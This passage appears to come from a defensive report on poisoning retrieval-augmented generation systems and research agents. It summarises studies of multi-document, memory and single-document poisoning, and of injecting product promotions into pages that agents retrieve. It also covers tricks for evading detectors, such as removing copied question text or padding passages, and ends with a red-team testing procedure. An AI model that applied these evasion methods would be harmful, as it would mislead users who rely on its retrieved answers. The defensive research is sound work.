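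Sites with the same owner still tend to share some traces. The owner may register all the domains in the same week, use the same page template or advertising account, or publish at the same hours. The sites may also need to send readers to the same shop or telephone number. Each trace is easy to remove, but the owner has to remove all of them from every site. A single mistake can permanently link two sites if the defender has kept old records.

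An attacker can also spread the false claim across several documents. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) wrote five documents for each question, made up mostly of harmless text. By default, only about 19 to 29 words of a 120-word paragraph supported the false answer, and some documents only hinted at it. The researchers tested 108 combinations of dataset, search method, number of documents retrieved, language model and number of databases.

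The attack depended on the system retrieving several of these documents together. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised attack success by 7.6 percentage points on average. When the system searched two databases, poisoning both instead of one raised success by 11.0 points. Adding a second database lowered success by 8.4 points, apparently because clean documents pushed the poisoned ones down the ranking.

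Pereira and colleagues report that the documents were much less conspicuous than ordinary poisoned ones. But they measured this with their own score, which is based on signs such as a direct statement of the false answer or commands to the model, and they had written the documents to avoid such signs. They didn't test a detector that compares documents with one another. Such a detector might find the five documents, because they still have to match the same question.

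*MemPoison* (2026) describes a similar attack on the memory of an AI agent. The attacker makes several harmless remarks in separate conversations, and the agent later combines them into a harmful conclusion. A check on each new memory finds nothing wrong. A record of who supplied each memory would at least show that the memories came from the same person, unless the attacker used several accounts.

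### Volunteers with real accounts

Some campaigns don't need false identities. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison (r/poisonai, according to a Reddit spokesperson), a Reddit forum that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members discuss how to corrupt AI systems by publishing false information. In June, coordinated posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a while DuckDuckGo's AI search summary presented this as fact.

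TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider protest movement that mainly wants to spoil future models' training data. Training takes months, so the DuckDuckGo answer about a supposed event that June almost certainly came from pages the system had just retrieved.

Tests for Sybils don't help here. The volunteers are separate people with their own computers, and many have years of ordinary activity and real connections to other users. The organisers don't pay for accounts, and banning one person doesn't affect the others.

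The volunteers have to choose the same target, and they have more influence if they post at about the same time. If a defender counts documents by narrow topic, even a few about a president dying of rabies would stand out, because there are normally almost none. The defender would have trouble seeing 50 extra posts in a count of everything published about an American president in a day. If the volunteers organise in public, a defender can also learn their targets by reading their forum.

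The volunteers' behaviour would look much like that of the gun control supporters whom Pacheco and colleagues found on Twitter. Counting posts from one forum as a single source is a mild response that suits both groups.

Reddit took no action against the forum because it considered the posts obvious satire. One post gave the vice president's age as 205. Almost any reader would recognise the joke, so judging the content was much easier than proving coordination, and a defender who looked only at metadata would have missed the best evidence.

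### When one document is enough

The argument from coordination is based on the premise that a campaign needs several documents. Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested this premise in *Prevented is Not Protected*, using the attack by Zou and colleagues and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted how many of 100 answers contained the attacker's answer.

| Dataset | One poisoned passage per question | Five | Cases with five in which one passage was enough by itself |
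|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60 | 96 | 96 of 96 |
| NQ | 64 | 92 | 91 of 92 |

The extra passages therefore made success more likely, but they rarely had to work together. Some of these answers only mentioned the false claim or rejected it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the single passage succeeded 35 times on HotpotQA and 42 times on NQ.

Newer attacks aim to succeed with one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes CorruptRAG, which uses only one because each additional document takes more effort and increases the risk of detection. AuthChain, another early single-document attack, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), adds signs of authority to make its document more convincing. Several recent attacks present the false answer as a correction or update to the true one.

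| Study | What it tested | Attack success without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| *DenialRAG* | CorruptRAG against GPT-5.5 on three datasets | 69–91% |
| *DenialRAG* | A direct false instruction against GPT-5.2 on three datasets | 91–99% |
| *Logic Hijacking of RAG* | Its own attack against Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets | 82%, 82% and 40% |
| *ToxicRAG* | Its own attack against four small models on three datasets | 61–91% |

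These results aren't directly comparable. *DenialRAG* used only questions that the system answered correctly without poison, and counted any answer containing the false claim as a success. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was stricter, counting an attack as successful only if the system retrieved the poisoned document from among 2.7 to 8.8 million others and a language model judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), poisoned documents competed with far fewer honest ones: 115 to 127 on NQ, 200 on HotpotQA and 9,139 on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

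A detector that looks for groups cannot catch these attacks, because they contain no group. The attacker gives up some success in exchange, with a drop from 92 to 64 on NQ.

### Editing a page that agents already use

An attacker may not even need a new document. Zhang and colleagues studied three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, using 176 questions on 11 subjects. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users post the content, such as Reddit and YouTube.

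The researchers intercepted the agents' search results rather than posting anything online. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the extract from one frequently retrieved page. The agents received the altered extract in most runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports named that product or business. When the researchers altered the extracts from three pages, 33% to 46% of reports did.

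The attack still worked on longer pages. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit discussions, and 18% to 31% of reports still named the invention, even though the addition made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. In a test with 460 questions about medical supplements, altering one page per subject led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10% of reports. Moderators of supplement forums had already reported similar manipulation.

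All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so current agents may be harder to fool. The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without publishing false information, so they instead counted how often those agents cited user-written pages. These pages supplied 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI's agent.

### What can catch a single document

A single document written to match a question may match it suspiciously well. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps in the similarity scores of the retrieved documents. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest questions, it caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA and 32 of the 64 on NQ when there was one poisoned passage per question. With five, it caught none of the 96 on HotpotQA and one of the 92 on NQ, because the poisoned passages filled the results and left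 no gap. A group detector has the opposite weakness, so the two could work well together, though an operator would get false alarms from both. The result may depend on these passages starting with a copy of the question, which makes their scores unusually high.

The other retrieved documents can also outvote a lone false one when the model answers from each document separately, as in RobustRAG. This defense therefore works better against a single document than against campaigns. *DenialRAG* reports that RobustRAG cut attack success to between 3% and 22% on two of the datasets, and to between 9% and 44% on HotpotQA. But Li and colleagues found that it reduces accuracy on honest questions.

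AstuteRAG has the model compare the documents with what it has already learned, so it can't help with facts the model hasn't learned. It reduced the success rates of all five attacks on GPT-5.2 to between 4% and 12%, but the smaller GPT-5-mini still gave the false answer 31% to 77% of the time. The attack by Zhao and colleagues still succeeded 21% to 46% of the time against AstuteRAG.

Adding correct documents also helps. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, adding a medium number cut the success rate of one version of CorruptRAG on NQ from 88% to 50%, and adding a large number cut it to 20%. The retrieval scores suggest that the benchmark inserted several poisoned texts per question, so an attack with only one might succeed less often.

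For edited pages, the defender needs records of each comment or revision, not just of the page, because a ten-year-old discussion may contain a comment that a new account posted yesterday. The defender can then hold back recent additions, as with Wikipedia edits. Another option is to block recommendations of any product that only one retrieved page mentions. That rule would have stopped most of the invented products in the single-page attack on research agents, but it would also exclude many genuine new businesses.

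Simpler defences did poorly in that study. The inserted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter for odd language would have removed them first. Blocking all user-written sites stopped the attack and lowered report quality only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that their score captures the loss of first-hand experience. Comparing reports with and without poison didn't reveal the attack, because the rest of the report hardly changed.

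### Testing with planted documents

An operator can measure these weaknesses by adding harmless test documents to a copy of the knowledge base and counting how many the detectors find:

1. Write documents about invented subjects, such as a lawnmower that doesn't exist, so that a leaked one can't hurt anybody. Record each document's identifier in a separate list that the detectors can't read.
2. Give the documents invented arrival times and sources, and replay them alongside a stored year of real arrivals. A 60-day campaign then takes minutes to test. For example, use campaigns of six that arrive over one day, one week or 60 days, from one, three or six sources, on quiet, average and busy topics. These choices give 27 combinations. Test single documents and edits to existing pages separately.
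3. Set every detector's threshold on honest documents that played no part in building it. Use the same false positive rate throughout, such as the 18 alarms a day that one reviewer can handle.
4. Check that the system retrieves the test documents for the intended questions, then measure recall for each combination.
5. Delete the copy and confirm that no test document has reached the live system.

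More campaigns give more precise results. If a detector catches half of 50 campaigns, its true recall could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. With 200 campaigns, the margin is seven points. Testing 50 campaigns for each of the 27 combinations requires 1,350 campaigns and 8,100 documents. The operator should add them in small batches, because thousands of planted documents could shift a threshold that depends on the whole collection, like CleanBase's.

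The style of the test documents can matter as much as their timing. Before running any detector, Kumar and Sahaym recommend checking how often the poisoned documents contain the target question word for word and how much their lengths differ from those of honest documents. After the copied question was deleted, one published filter missed 76% of poisoned passages, up from 19%. When Kumar and Sahaym padded short medical passages to a normal length, their own detector missed 98.6% of them, up from none.

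The padding result also shows why the false positive rate has to be held constant. The detector still ranked a poisoned passage above an honest one about 95% of the time, which on its own would have made it look reliable. But nearly all the poisoned passages now scored below the threshold in use, so the detector missed them. With a new threshold that flagged 5% of honest documents, it missed 32% of the poisoned passages. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations gave no false positive rate for the threshold they used.

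If the defence changes answers as well as raising alarms, the operator should ask each question with and without the test documents, both with the defence on and with it off. Dahal and Xiong did this with their own version of TrustRAG. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the defence appeared to remove the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduce it into 20 others. They read all 40 pairs of responses and found that only 16 of the removals and six of the introductions were genuine. Most of the other cases involved a response that mentioned the false answer but cast doubt on it.

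The operator should repeat the test after any change to the embedding model, passage length, number of documents retrieved, crawler or thresholds. Some of the test campaigns should stay the same so that results are comparable, and the rest should be written anew each time by somebody who knows how the detectors work and has a fixed budget and deadline. If recall on busy topics drops from 60% to 5% when that person spends $450 and waits two months, the operator knows how much money and time it takes to evade the system.
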